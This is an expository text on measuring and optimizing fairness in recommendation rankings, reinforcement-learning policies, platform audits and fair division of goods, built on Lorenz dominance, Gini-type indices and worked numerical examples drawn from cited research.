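People pay more attention to the top of a list than to the bottom, so researchers give each position an exposure weight that never increases down the list. One common choice is 1/log₂(1 + k) for position k, which gives the first three positions weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. In music recommendation, for example, a song's benefit is its exposure, the total weight of its positions across all listeners' lists. A listener's benefit is the sum, over the songs in their list, of each song's relevance to them times the weight of its position. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of fairness on these two benefits and treats each item as standing for its producer.

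Suppose Ana and Ben each get a list of two songs, X and Y. The first place in the list has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of 0.5. Song X has a relevance of 1 to both listeners, and song Y has a relevance of 0.8 to Ana and 0.4 to Ben.

| Policy | Ana's benefit | Ben's benefit | Exposure of X | Exposure of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X first for both | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Y first for Ana, X first for Ben | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
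| X first for Ana, Y first for Ben | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The service can also choose the lists at random. If it puts Y first on half of Ana's visits and always puts X first for Ben, Ana's average benefit is 1.35 and Y's exposure is 1.25.

### Lorenz efficiency

A ranking policy is Lorenz efficient if no other available policy has generalized Lorenz curves for users and for items that are both at least as high at every point, with at least one of them higher somewhere. Do and colleagues call a ranking fair when it meets this condition.

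Putting Y first for Ben fails the test because putting Y first for Ana gives the songs the same exposure and raises the running totals of the listeners' benefits from 0.9 and 2.3 to 1.2 and 2.5. The other two policies in the table are efficient. Putting X first for both is better for the listeners, and putting Y first for Ana is better for the songs.

The definition involves no comparison between a listener's benefit and a musician's, which makes it conservative but weak. If only one policy gives listeners the highest possible total, that policy is Lorenz efficient however little exposure some musicians get, because the listeners' curve ends lower under every other policy. Lorenz efficiency rules out waste and needless inequality, but it does not require a service to give up any relevance to benefit musicians.

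Minimizing an inequality index is also safer for songs than for users. The number of users and the position weights fix the total exposure, so whatever one song loses, others gain. Total relevance can fall, so a service that minimized inequality among its users might give the best-served users worse lists without improving anyone else's.

### Choosing among the efficient rankings

To pick one policy, Do and colleagues maximize

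(1 − λ) Σ ψ(user's benefit, α₁) + λ Σ ψ(item's exposure, α₂)

where ψ is the same family of powers and logarithms that Heidari and colleagues derived from their axioms. The number λ sets how much weight the items get, and α₁ and α₂ set how strongly the function favours the worse-off on each side.

If λ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and both α₁ and α₂ are below 1, every policy that maximizes this function is Lorenz efficient. Each sum adds up an increasing, strictly concave function of the benefits, so it rises whenever the generalized Lorenz curve on its side rises, and does not fall unless that curve does. If a maximizing policy were not Lorenz efficient, some alternative would raise one of the sums without lowering the other. That alternative would have a higher value, so the original policy could not be a maximum.

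With λ = ½ and logarithms on both sides, the best policy for Ana and Ben always puts X first for Ben, and puts Y first for Ana two-thirds of the time. If λ is below about 0.22, the best policy always puts X first for both. As λ approaches 1, it comes closer to always putting Y first for Ana.

A real service has far too many possible lists to compare one by one, and a song's exposure depends on everyone's list. Do and colleagues handle this with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1950s method that improves a solution in small steps. At each step, the algorithm scores every song for each listener by adding two amounts. The first is the song's relevance to the listener multiplied by how much welfare would rise if that listener benefited slightly more. The second is how much welfare would rise if the song got slightly more exposure. The algorithm then sorts each list by these scores and mixes the result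 into the current lottery. At the solution for Ana and Ben, the two songs' scores are tied for Ana, which is why a lottery is best for her. For Ben, X scores well above Y.

### What happened on music and friendship data

Do and colleagues tested the method on listening histories from the music site Last.fm, with about 1,900 users and the 2,500 most popular artists. They estimated how much each user would like each artist and treated the estimates as the truth, so the results concern only the ranking step. When they measured inequality of exposure by the Gini index, their method gave users more total benefit than three rival methods wherever the Gini was 0.5 or lower. When they used the standard deviation instead, a rival that penalizes the standard deviation unsurprisingly did best, so which method won depended on the choice of index.

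A comparison with an earlier method by Patro and colleagues shows why the whole curve is more informative than an index. At the same level of inequality between artists, the worst-off 10% and 25% of users did about equally well under both methods. The Gini index among users was slightly higher under the welfare method, but only because better-off users gained more.

On dating and friendship sites, users are also the items being recommended, so each person benefits both from the people they see and from the people who see them. Do and colleagues prove that in some cases a strong enough penalty on unequal benefits leaves every user worse off than the welfare method does, and in the limit drives everyone's benefit to zero by recommending users to people they have no chance of matching with.

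Another experiment simulated a friendship task with data from 13,000 Twitter users, counting two people as a match if they followed each other. Lowering α from 1 to −5 raised the combined benefit of the worst-off 10% from 120 to 280, but the total for all users fell from about 17,000 to 6,400. Everyone else together lost about 67 units for each unit the bottom tenth gained. By the theorem, the ranking at −5 is Lorenz efficient, so a designer who thinks this loss is too large needs a reason other than Lorenz dominance to reject it.

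The benefits are also uncertain. A service usually observes clicks or likes instead of preferences, and Do and colleagues warn that these proxies must be comparable between users. If Ana clicks on almost everything and Ben on almost nothing, the system may count Ben as worse off and favour him, even if both enjoy their lists equally.

### The generalized Gini welfare function

A different family of welfare functions gives each person a weight that depends on their rank. Sort the benefits from lowest to highest, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎. The generalized Gini welfare function is

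W = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with 1 = w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0

so a person with a larger benefit never has a larger weight. Suppose three people have benefits of 2, 4 and 12, and the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Then W is 2 + 2.67 + 4, or 8.67. If 3 units move from the best-off person to the worst-off, the sorted benefits become 4, 5 and 9, and W rises to 10.33. With these evenly spaced weights and a fixed total, maximizing W is the same as minimizing the Gini index, which falls here from 0.37 to 0.19.

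One can also calculate W from the generalized Lorenz curve. The running totals of the original benefits are 2, 6 and 18, and a third of their sum is again 8.67. Other weights emphasize other parts of the curve. A designer who cares only about the worst-off quarter of users can put all the weight on the running total for that quarter.

Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, use this family because every Lorenz-efficient ranking maximizes W for some choice of weights. The sums of powers and logarithms lack this property, so a designer who uses them may be unable to reach some efficient rankings. Conversely, with positive, strictly decreasing weights, any ranking that maximizes W on both sides is Lorenz efficient. However, rank-based weights violate Heidari and colleagues' axiom about unconcerned people.

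Rank-based weights also create kinks in W. In the example, each extra unit for the person with 2 adds 1 to W until that person reaches 4. After that they are no longer the worst-off and each further unit adds only 2/3, so the slope at exactly 4 is undefined. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm uses slopes to calculate its scores, and using either 1 or 2/3 at that point can leave it stuck.

Do and Usunier therefore replace W with a smoothed version, its Moreau envelope, which moves the weights of people with nearly equal benefits closer together. A parameter β controls the amount of smoothing. With β = 1, people with benefits of 3.9 and 4.1 have weights of 0.93 and 0.73 instead of 1 and 0.67, and two people tied at 4 both have 0.83. Once the gap in benefits exceeds a third of a unit, the weights return to their original values. The algorithm lowers β towards zero as it runs, so the smoothed problem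 approaches the original one. Finding the smoothed weights takes little more computation than sorting the benefits.

On Last.fm, the version without smoothing settled on a worse solution. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings from which the researchers took 15,000 users and 15,000 films, the unsmoothed version reached the best solution but took longer. The smoothed version also ran for more steps than the earlier welfare functions did, with 5,000 against 1,000 on Last.fm and 50,000 against 5,000 on MovieLens.

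In the experiments, the new method gave better trade-offs between user benefit and the Gini index of exposure, whether benefit was totalled over all users or only the worst-off quarter or half. Do and Usunier expected this because they had set the weights to match each test. The results show that the algorithm can find good solutions to the problem it is given, but they give no reason to prefer one set of weights to another. The model is also static, so it leaves out how users' tastes and the catalogue change in response to recommendations.

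### Policies that act over time

A traffic-light controller makes repeated decisions, and each one affects which cars are waiting when it makes the next. In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error to learn a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The program usually maximizes one total reward, but if its decisions affect several people, it can record a separate reward for each. A person's benefit is then the long-run reward they can expect under the policy, often with later rewards counting for less.

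Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing policies by a welfare function that is symmetric, satisfies the strict transfer principle and rises whenever anyone gains. He tested one such function, the generalized Gini, on a simulated junction with eight lanes, giving the most weight to drivers in the lane with the longest wait. The average wait was 427.05 time steps, 1.5% longer than the 420.72 under a controller that minimized the average. A graph shows that waits were more even across the lanes, but Weng does not quantify the reduction in inequality.

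Weng is less convinced by leximin, which ranks giving everyone 1 above giving one person 0 and everyone else 100. He considers that ranking debatable.

### The smallest relation that respects both principles

Someone who does not want to choose a welfare function can still eliminate policies by counting two changes as improvements: a Pareto improvement and a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) relies on a theorem that one policy's generalized Lorenz curve dominates another's exactly when some sequence of these changes leads from the second policy's benefits to the first's.

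For example, (11, 11) is better than (12, 9). Moving one unit from the person with 12 to the person with 9 gives (11, 10), and adding one unit for the second person gives (11, 11).

Lorenz dominance is therefore the smallest transitive relation that respects both Pareto dominance and the transfer principle. A relation is transitive if a is better than c whenever a is better than b and b is better than c. Anyone who accepts the two principles and transitivity must accept every ranking that Lorenz dominance makes, but need not accept any other. These commitments rule out every policy except the Lorenz-optimal ones, which are those that no other policy Lorenz-dominates.

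Lorenz dominance can rule out all but a few policies. Suppose a policy makes twenty decisions, each of which gives a reward to one of two people, and the reward starts at 1 and doubles each time. There are more than a million ways to divide the total, and all of them are Pareto optimal, since one person can gain only if the other loses. Only two are Lorenz optimal: the most equal division and the same division with the two people swapped.

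But after a small change, Lorenz dominance can fail to rule out any of them. Suppose Cleo starts with nothing and Dan with 18 units. The policy first gives either 1 unit to Cleo or 2 to Dan, and then either 2 units to Cleo or 4 to Dan.

| Cleo | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 22 | 23 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 |

Each extra unit for Cleo takes two from Dan, so the worst-off person's benefit rises as the total falls, and none of the four outcomes Lorenz-dominates another. If the rewards keep doubling and Dan's head start is large enough, every further decision doubles the number of Lorenz-optimal policies. Perny and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the number of these policies can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

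They suggest keeping a small sample instead. A sample covers the Lorenz-optimal policies to within 10% if, for each of them, it contains a policy whose running totals are at least as high once multiplied by 1.1. In a version of the construction with hundreds of millions of Lorenz-optimal policies, two policies were enough. On random problems with three people, searching for Lorenz-optimal policies directly took about 5 seconds, compared with 169 seconds for approximating all the Pareto-optimal policies first. But the method is guaranteed to be fast only for a fixed number of people, and its running time can grow exponentially as that number rises, so it suits a choice among a few groups much better than a platform with thousands of users.

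### Learning a set of fair policies

*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2024) presents Lorenz Conditioned Networks, a method for training a neural network to produce many policies at once. The network picks each action based on the current situation, the time left and a target reward for each group. It learns by imitating past runs, and the researchers raise the targets slightly to encourage better ones. The method keeps the runs closest to the Lorenz-optimal ones as examples, whereas an earlier method, Pareto Conditioned Networks, kept those closest to the Pareto-optimal ones.

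The researchers tested the networks on planning a transport line in Xi'an and another in Amsterdam. They divided each city's map into two to ten groups by house price and measured a group's benefit as the share of its travel demand that the line served. The transfer principle here applies to groups, so it ignores differences between people within a group. The table gives normalized results for Xi'an. Sen welfare is the total benefit multiplied by one minus the Gini index, and hypervolume measures how wide a range of good trade-offs the policies offer.

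| Groups | Sen welfare, Pareto network | Sen welfare, Lorenz network | Hypervolume, Pareto network | Hypervolume, Lorenz network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The Lorenz network's advantage in Sen welfare is partly built in, because that measure rewards equality. The hypervolume results are more surprising, since the Pareto network is designed to produce this kind of range. Michailidis and colleagues explain that the number of Pareto-optimal policies grows so fast that the network can no longer learn them well. With ten groups, the Pareto network ended up with more than sixty policies, while the Lorenz network had fewer than ten.

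Lorenz dominance left some lopsided policies in place. Neither of the benefit pairs (8, 0) and (3, 4) dominates the other, because the first has the higher total and the second has the higher minimum. The researchers did not want the network to imitate runs like (8, 0), so in one variant they took the run with the highest total, divided that total equally, and kept the runs closest to this equal division. This variant favors equality more strongly than the transfer principle and Pareto dominance require.

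They also offer a relaxation parameter, here called r, for planners who want more options. The method sorts each policy's benefits from lowest to highest and gives each position a score equal to r times the benefit there plus (1 − r) times the running total. One policy dominates another if its scores are at least as high at every position and higher at one or more. At r = 0, this is Lorenz dominance. At r = 1, it compares the sorted benefits directly, worst-off person with worst-off person and so on up. As r rises, fewer policies are dominated, so more remain for planners to choose from.

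For example, (5, 5) dominates (2, 7) when r is at most one third. At r = 0.5, the equal pair gives 5 and 7.5 and the unequal pair gives 2 and 8, so neither dominates and both remain.

Michailidis and colleagues present r as a way to adjust the strictness of the fairness requirement, but any value above zero violates the transfer principle. At r = 0.1, a transfer that turns (6, 14) into (10, 10) lowers the second number from 19.4 to 19, so the equal pair no longer dominates. The same happens with every transfer that keeps people in order, because the giver's benefit falls while the running total at the giver's position stays the same. With two people, an equalizing change counts as an improvement only if the total also rises by at least r/(1 − r) of what the better-off person gives up.

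### Audits of real platforms

Inequality measures can also describe what a platform already does. In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022), Twitter researchers measured how unevenly the service's algorithmic timeline distributed exposure among authors. Their method required no demographic data and let them identify which content-suggestion algorithms contributed most to the skew.

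Researchers outside a platform have less data to work with. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 automated accounts on X (formerly Twitter) for six weeks during the 2024 US presidential election. They recorded posts that the "For You" timeline showed from accounts the automated users did not follow. Exposure was concentrated on a few popular accounts and was most unequal in the timelines of right-leaning users.

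Such audits often use the top share instead of the Gini index, for example the percentage of all views that go to the top 1% of authors. The top share is easier to explain, but it equals one minus the height of the Lorenz curve at a single point, so it meets only the weak form of the transfer principle. It does not change, for instance, when views move from an author in the middle to one with almost none.

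The Gini index has the opposite weakness when exposure is very concentrated. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 authors share all the views equally, which gives a Gini of 0.99. If 50 authors share them equally instead, five times as many authors have an audience, but the index falls only to 0.95.

Neither measure can show whether an algorithm caused the inequality. Some authors post more often or attract more interest, so exposure would be uneven even in a chronological timeline. An auditor needs to compare the algorithm with such a timeline or with another algorithm on the same platform. And because both measures are anonymous, they would not change if left-wing and right-wing authors swapped audiences. To detect political bias, Ye and colleagues had to compare exposure by political leaning.

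### When a Gini of zero is out of reach

An otherwise fair comparison of Gini values can mislead if the platforms have different numbers of slots and items. When there are fewer slots than items, some items get no slot, so a Gini of zero may be unattainable. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2023) examines this and other problems.

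Suppose a site shows ten films to each of 100 users, filling 1,000 slots that all count equally. If the catalogue has 5,000 films, the most equal result possible is to show 1,000 of them once each and leave out the other 4,000, which gives a Gini of 0.8. The most unequal result is to show everyone the same ten films, which gives a Gini of 0.998. A Gini of 0.85 is therefore only about a quarter of the way from the lowest possible value to the highest, even though it may look extremely unfair.

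The lowest possible Gini also depends on the size of the catalogue, even if the algorithm stays the same. If the catalogue grows to 10,000 films, the minimum rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so a site that was as equal as possible before and after would appear to have become less fair. With only 500 films, the same site could show each one twice and reach zero. Having more slots than films doesn't guarantee that zero is possible, because the slots may not divide evenly. With 300 films, the most equal split gives some films four showings and others three, for a Gini of about 0.07.

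One remedy is to rescale the index so that 0 is the most equal result the site could achieve and 1 is the most unequal. Another is to measure each film's average exposure over many random draws, since a site that picks films at random can give all 5,000 the same expected exposure. The Gini of these averages is zero, although at least 4,000 films still go unseen in any single draw.

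## Dividing a fixed stock: when every compatible measure picks the same allocation

Perfect equality can be impossible because there are too few slots, as on the film site, or because some people cannot use some of the items. Suppose a charity has four food parcels of equal size. Ana can eat from any parcel, Ben only from parcels 3 and 4, and Cam only from parcel 4. A person's benefit is the number of usable parcels they get. If every parcel goes to someone who can use it, Ana gets parcels 1 and 2, and the charity has six ways to hand out the other two.

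| Parcel 3 | Parcel 4 | Ana, Ben, Cam | Total of the worst-off | Total of the two worst-off | Total of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | 4, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ana | Ben | 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Ana | Cam | 3, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | Ana | 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | Ben | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | Cam | 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

At every point, the last row's running total is at least as high as any other row's, so (2, 1, 1) Lorenz-dominates the other allocations. Every strictly Schur-convex index is lowest for that allocation, so the charity doesn't need to decide which index to use or how averse to inequality to be.

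Discarding parcel 2 would still score better on an inequality index alone, because everyone could then have exactly one, but (2, 1, 1) has the higher generalized Lorenz curve.

### Transfers along a chain

Suppose the charity has given parcels 1, 2 and 3 to Ana and parcel 4 to Ben. Cam has nothing and cannot use anything Ana has. But Ana can pass parcel 3 to Ben, and Ben can pass parcel 4 to Cam. Ana ends up with one parcel fewer, Cam with one more and Ben with the same number, so the chain has the effect of a single transfer from Ana to Cam.

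In *Optimal Allocations under Strongly Pigou-Dalton Criteria*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call an allocation stable if no such chain leads from one person to another who has at least two fewer items. They consider only full allocations, in which every item goes to someone who can use it. They prove that, for any index that meets anonymity and the strict transfer principle, the stable allocations are exactly the ones that minimize it.

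For one half of the proof, an allocation that minimizes the index must be stable, because otherwise some transfer would lower the index. For the other half, we compare any allocation with a leximin one and draw an arrow from giver to receiver for each item that has to change hands. The arrows form loops and chains, and the loops leave everyone's count unchanged. If the first allocation is not leximin, carrying out the chains one after another must at some point improve it by the leximin standard. Only a chain that starts at someone with at least two more items than the person at its end can do that. The person at the start of a chain never gains items and the person at the end never loses any, so the gap was at least as wide at the outset and the first allocation was not stable. Every stable allocation is therefore leximin. All leximin allocations have the same counts once sorted, so they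 have the same value on every index.

Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations for Matroid Rank Valuations*, had already proved a similar result for a wider class of preferences. Each extra item must be worth either 0 or 1 to a person, and an item that adds nothing to a bundle must still add nothing after the bundle grows. This covers a student who wants two courses but can take only one because they clash. Under these conditions, the same allocations are leximin, have the highest Nash welfare, and minimize any symmetric, strictly convex function over full-welfare allocations. In the same setting, Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2020), in *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations*, prove that a Lorenz-dominant allocation always exists.

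Equality also does not reduce total benefit here. Benabbou and colleagues show that with these preferences, every Pareto-optimal allocation has the highest possible total. In the kidney exchange example, by contrast, leximin reduced the number of matches.

The condition on preferences excludes goods that people need in combination. Suppose one person has a single red shoe, another has a pair of blue ones, and only a matching pair is useful. Giving one blue shoe to the first person would eliminate the second person's benefit without helping the first.

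### Computing the allocation

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm for whole items adds them one at a time. For each new item, it finds the person with the fewest items whom a chain of handovers can reach, and carries out that chain. Suppose the charity takes the parcels in reverse order:

1. Nobody has anything yet, so parcel 4 can go to anyone, say Ana.
2. Parcel 3 goes to Ben, who has none.
3. Only Ana can use parcel 2. She takes it and passes parcel 4 to Cam, who has none.
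4. Ana takes parcel 1, because she has nothing left that Ben or Cam could use.

The result is (2, 1, 1). The running time is proportional to m²n for m items and n people, so dividing 1,000 parcels among 100 people takes roughly 100 million steps.

There may be several optimal allocations. If Ben could also use parcel 2, he and Ana would share parcels 1 to 3, two for one and one for the other, while Cam would always get parcel 4. Zhu and colleagues show that people and items always fall into layers like these. In every optimal allocation, the items in a layer go to the people in that layer, and the number each person gets varies by at most one from one optimal allocation to another.

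The layers also solve the problem when the charity can split the goods, in which case Ana and Ben would get 1.5 parcels each. The algorithm cuts each item into 2n² pieces, treats the pieces as whole items to find the layers, and then shares each layer's items equally among its people. The pieces are small enough because each layer's level is a whole number of items divided by a whole number of people, so two different levels are at least 1/n² apart. The guaranteed running time rises to the order of m²n⁵. For 100 people, that is 100 million times the guaranteed time for whole items, so the guarantee is of little practical use at that size.

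### What the agreement leaves open

The measures all rank the same allocation as best, but they can rank the others differently. Zhu and colleagues give the example of (0, 5, 9) and (2, 2, 10), whose Lorenz curves cross. The Gini and GE(2) rank these two allocations in opposite orders. If an outside rule blocks the best allocation, the choice of index can therefore matter.

Lorenz dominance also cannot break ties, and a careless tie-breaking rule can reward lying. In an example from Babaioff and colleagues, there are two items and three people who each want both. The rule gives priority to anyone who asks for only one item, and otherwise follows a list. If everyone is honest, the third person on the list gets nothing, but that person can get an item by pretending to want only that one. Babaioff and colleagues prove that people have no incentive to lie if the priority order is fixed before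 anyone reports what they want and nobody is given an item that adds nothing for them. If the order is also random, nobody would prefer another person's prospects to their own before the draw.

Equal numbers may not be the right aim. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, describe eight goods, of which one person wants the first four and another the last six. A split of four each is envy-free, because neither person would rather have the other's share. A split of two and six is also envy-free, because the first person wants only two of the other's six goods. Both splits are efficient too, since every good goes to someone who wants it. Envy-freeness and efficiency therefore don't decide between the splits, while the transfer principle selects four each.

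Brandl and colleagues then reach the same rule from five conditions that do not include the transfer principle:

- Taking one item away from another person's bundle is always enough to remove any envy of it.
- Nobody gains by misreporting what they want.
- Renaming the items makes no difference to how well anyone does.
- The rule hands out every item that somebody wants, and no others.
- If a person stops wanting an item they did not get, the allocation stays the same.

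When each recipient either values an item or doesn't, and a bundle is worth the number of valued items in it, any rule that meets all five conditions must choose a leximin allocation. Someone who rejects the transfer principle but accepts these conditions must therefore also choose a leximin allocation.

Lorenz-dominant allocations agree less with other standards of fairness once courses can clash or other limits apply. A person's maximin share is the most they could guarantee themselves if they divided the items into one bundle per person and received the worst bundle. Babaioff and colleagues show that a Lorenz-dominant allocation may give someone as little as half of this share. Yet Barman and Verma (2020) prove in *Existence and Computation of Maximin Fair Allocations Under Matroid-Rank Valuations* that there is always an allocation with the highest total value that gives everyone their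 full maximin share.

### When deliveries arrive one at a time

A food bank often has to hand out each delivery before it knows what will come next. Water-filling is a simple rule for this. Each delivery goes first to the eligible recipient with the least so far, until that recipient has as much as the next, then to both equally, and so on. The name comes from the way water fills the lowest part of a basin first. The table applies the rule to five deliveries for four food pantries, using the numbers from an example by Banerjee and colleagues.

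| Delivery | Amount | Eligible pantries | Water-filling gives | Totals for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | B, D | 1 each | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 5 | A, B, C | 2 to A, 1 to B, 2 to C | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 2 | C | 2 to C | 2, 2, 4, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | B, D | 1 to D | 2, 2, 4, 2 |
| 5 | 2 | C, D | 2 to D | 2, 2, 4, 4 |

If the food bank had known the whole schedule in advance, it could have given each pantry 3 by sending more of the second delivery to A, which had no later chance to receive food, and less to C.

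Without foresight, no rule can always match the best result in hindsight, so Banerjee and colleagues compare rules by their worst cases. Suppose A and B can both use the first unit, but only one of them can use the second. Water-filling splits the first unit equally, so they end with 0.5 and 1.5 whoever can use the second. A rule that gives the whole first unit to A ends with 1 each if B can use the second, but with 2 and 0 if A can. Water-filling gives a less equal result than this rule in the first case, but its worst case is better.

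Under the general theorem, for any alternative rule that makes no random choices and any schedule, there is a second schedule with the same number of recipients and deliveries and the same total. The alternative's result on this second schedule is at least as unequal, in the majorization order, as water-filling's on the original, while the best result in hindsight is at least as equal as on the original. The alternative's worst-case shortfall from hindsight is therefore at least as large as water-filling's on every Schur-convex index and every Schur-concave welfare function, whether the shortfall is a difference or a ratio. Water-filling achieves this without knowing the measure, the number of deliveries or the amount to come.

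Random choices can do better than water-filling under some measures. If each recipient in the two-unit example needs more than half a unit for the food to be any use, water-filling fails because it leaves one of them with exactly half. Tossing a coin for the whole first unit has a one-half chance of giving both recipients enough, provided the schedule does not depend on the toss. Banerjee and colleagues use a threshold of this kind to show that the theorem does not extend to random rules for every Schur-concave measure. It does extend when the welfare function is symmetric and concave, but a threshold is not concave.

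The best possible guarantee can still be poor. Suppose four pantries can use the first unit, three of them the second, two the third and only one the last. Under water-filling, the first pantry to drop out ends up with 0.25 units and the last with about 2.08, though each could have had 1. In general, water-filling guarantees the worst-off of n recipients only 1/n of what the worst-off would get under the best allocation chosen in hindsight, or 1% with 100 recipients. A food bank that can forecast its deliveries may have good reason to depart from the rule.

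Deo-Campo Vuong (2026), in *Optimal Online Equitable Allocation with Indivisible Resources*, proves the corresponding result for indivisible items. The Brick-Laying rule gives each item to the eligible recipient with the fewest so far. When several items arrive together, it chooses the assignment with the lowest sum of squared totals. In one example, three servers handle five requests in two batches. After the first batch, the rule can leave totals of either (2, 1, 0) or (1, 2, 0), which are equally good. It happens to choose the first and ends with (3, 1, 1), but the second would have led to (2, 2, 1).

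The guarantee holds for all the same measures, and also against random rules if later requests can depend on earlier assignments. It does not cover random rules when the schedule is fixed in advance, so some of them may do better in that case.

### Packages of unequal size

Now suppose the charity's parcels differ in weight. Ana already has 1 kg of food, Ben has none and Cam has 2 kg. A sealed 5 kg parcel suits Ana or Ben, and a sealed 2 kg parcel suits Ben or Cam.

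| 5 kg parcel | 2 kg parcel | Ana, Ben, Cam | Total of the worst-off | Total of the two worst-off | Total of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | 6, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Ben | Cam | 1, 5, 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Ana | Cam | 6, 0, 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Ben | Ben | 1, 7, 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Each of the first two allocations dominates the last two, but the Lorenz curves of the first two cross. Leximin and Nash welfare rank (6, 2, 2) higher, GE(2) ranks (1, 5, 4) higher, and the Gini coefficient is the same for both. If the charity opened the parcels, it could give everyone 3⅓ kg, and the measures would agree again.

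Unequal sizes also make the search harder. With only two people who can both use every parcel, finding a leximin allocation would reveal whether the parcels can be divided into two sets of equal total weight. Deciding this is a standard NP-hard problem, and Benabbou and colleagues use it to prove that leximin and Nash welfare are hard to compute in such cases.

Even a small difference in how much people gain from the same item can make the measures disagree. Babaioff and colleagues consider two items that are each worth slightly more to one person than to the other, say 1.1 against 1. Giving both items to the first person yields 2.2 and 0, while giving each person one yields 1.1 and 1. The first allocation has the higher total and the second has the higher minimum, so neither dominates. Restricting the choice to allocations with the highest total no longer helps, because only the first allocation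 qualifies.

### Which allocations come close

Work shifts fit well if people mainly care how many they get. Babaioff and colleagues give the example of arts students who work as museum guides, where the museum may also bar a student from working two shifts on one day. But even a mild preference between shifts can give people a reason to lie. Suppose two students each want one shift, and both slightly prefer Saturday to Sunday. A student who might not get Saturday can claim to be unavailable on Sunday, and a museum that wants to fill both shifts then has to give that student Saturday.

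Course places are similar. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) tests Yankee Swap, an algorithm that finds Lorenz-dominant allocations, using a survey of students' preferences for computer science courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In the theory, every course a student wants is equally good, which is doubtful for someone who needs one particular course to graduate.

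Water-filling suits bulk food such as rice because a food bank can divide it, but sealed mixed parcels raise the problem of unequal packages. It also suits server time when requests take about the same amount of work, but one long job among many short ones raises the same problem as a large parcel. It does not suit places in a ranking, because they are not equally valuable, or hours of home care, because clients' needs differ.

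Public housing may fit this model when the goods are individual flats, but the resulting allocation may still be questionable. Benabbou and colleagues note that applicants in Singapore choose a block and cannot rank the flats within it, so their preferences are close to yes or no. They suggest treating each ethnic group as a single recipient whose benefit is the number of flats its members get. Suppose groups of 900 and 100 applicants compete for 200 flats that any of them would accept. The Lorenz-dominant allocation gives each group 100 flats, so everyone in the smaller group gets a flat but only one in nine in the larger group does. A designer could avoid this by giving larger groups more weight. *A General Framework for Fair Allocation under Matroid Rank Valuations* (Viswanathan and Zick, 2022) shows how to compute weighted leximin allocations efficiently. But a weighted rule gives up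 anonymity between groups, and the transfer principle does not determine what the weights should be.

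## People with different needs, merits or claims

Weights for large and small groups are one case of a wider problem. Under anonymity, the only difference between people that can count is how much they receive. This is a minor problem for income comparisons. An economist comparing Ashby with Brook has a list of incomes, and if the residents are alike in every other way, as Dalton's argument assumed, it can't matter which of them has 10 and which has 40.

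An algorithm that allocates care is meant to distinguish between people with different needs, but an anonymous inequality index ignores who receives which amount. If a fault swapped the hours of a client who cannot get out of bed alone with those of a client who wants help with the shopping, every such index would stay the same.

Applying the transfer principle can mean taking treatment away from the person who needs it more. Suppose a clinic has 9 hours of treatment for two patients, a sicker one who needs 10 hours and a healthier one who needs 2. If the sicker patient gets 7 hours and the healthier one gets 2, the sicker patient counts as better off because they have more hours. Under the principle, moving 2.5 hours to the healthier patient is an improvement, even though that patient would then have more than twice the hours they need and the sicker patient would be 5.5 hours short.

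### Adjusting for need

The usual solution is to keep the axioms but measure benefit by a number that accounts for need, instead of by hours alone. Anonymity then holds in a weaker form, in which the index stays the same if two people swap both their hours and their needs. Few people would object to that, but there is more than one way to adjust hours for need.

| What the clinic equalizes | Hours (sicker, healthier) | Share of need met | Shortfall in hours |
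|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 4.5, 4.5 | 45%, 225% | 5.5, none |
| Hours, up to each patient's need | 7, 2 | 70%, 100% | 3, 0 |
| Share of need met | 7.5, 1.5 | 75%, 75% | 2.5, 0.5 |
| Shortfall | 8.5, 0.5 | 85%, 25% | 1.5, 1.5 |

Any inequality index is zero for equal shares when computed from shares, and for equal shortfalls when computed from shortfalls, so an index can't decide between them. The transfer principle doesn't help either. Of the last three rows, it ranks 7 and 2 as the most equal division in hours and 8.5 and 0.5 as the least, but it reverses that order in shortfalls, which add up to 3 in all three rows.

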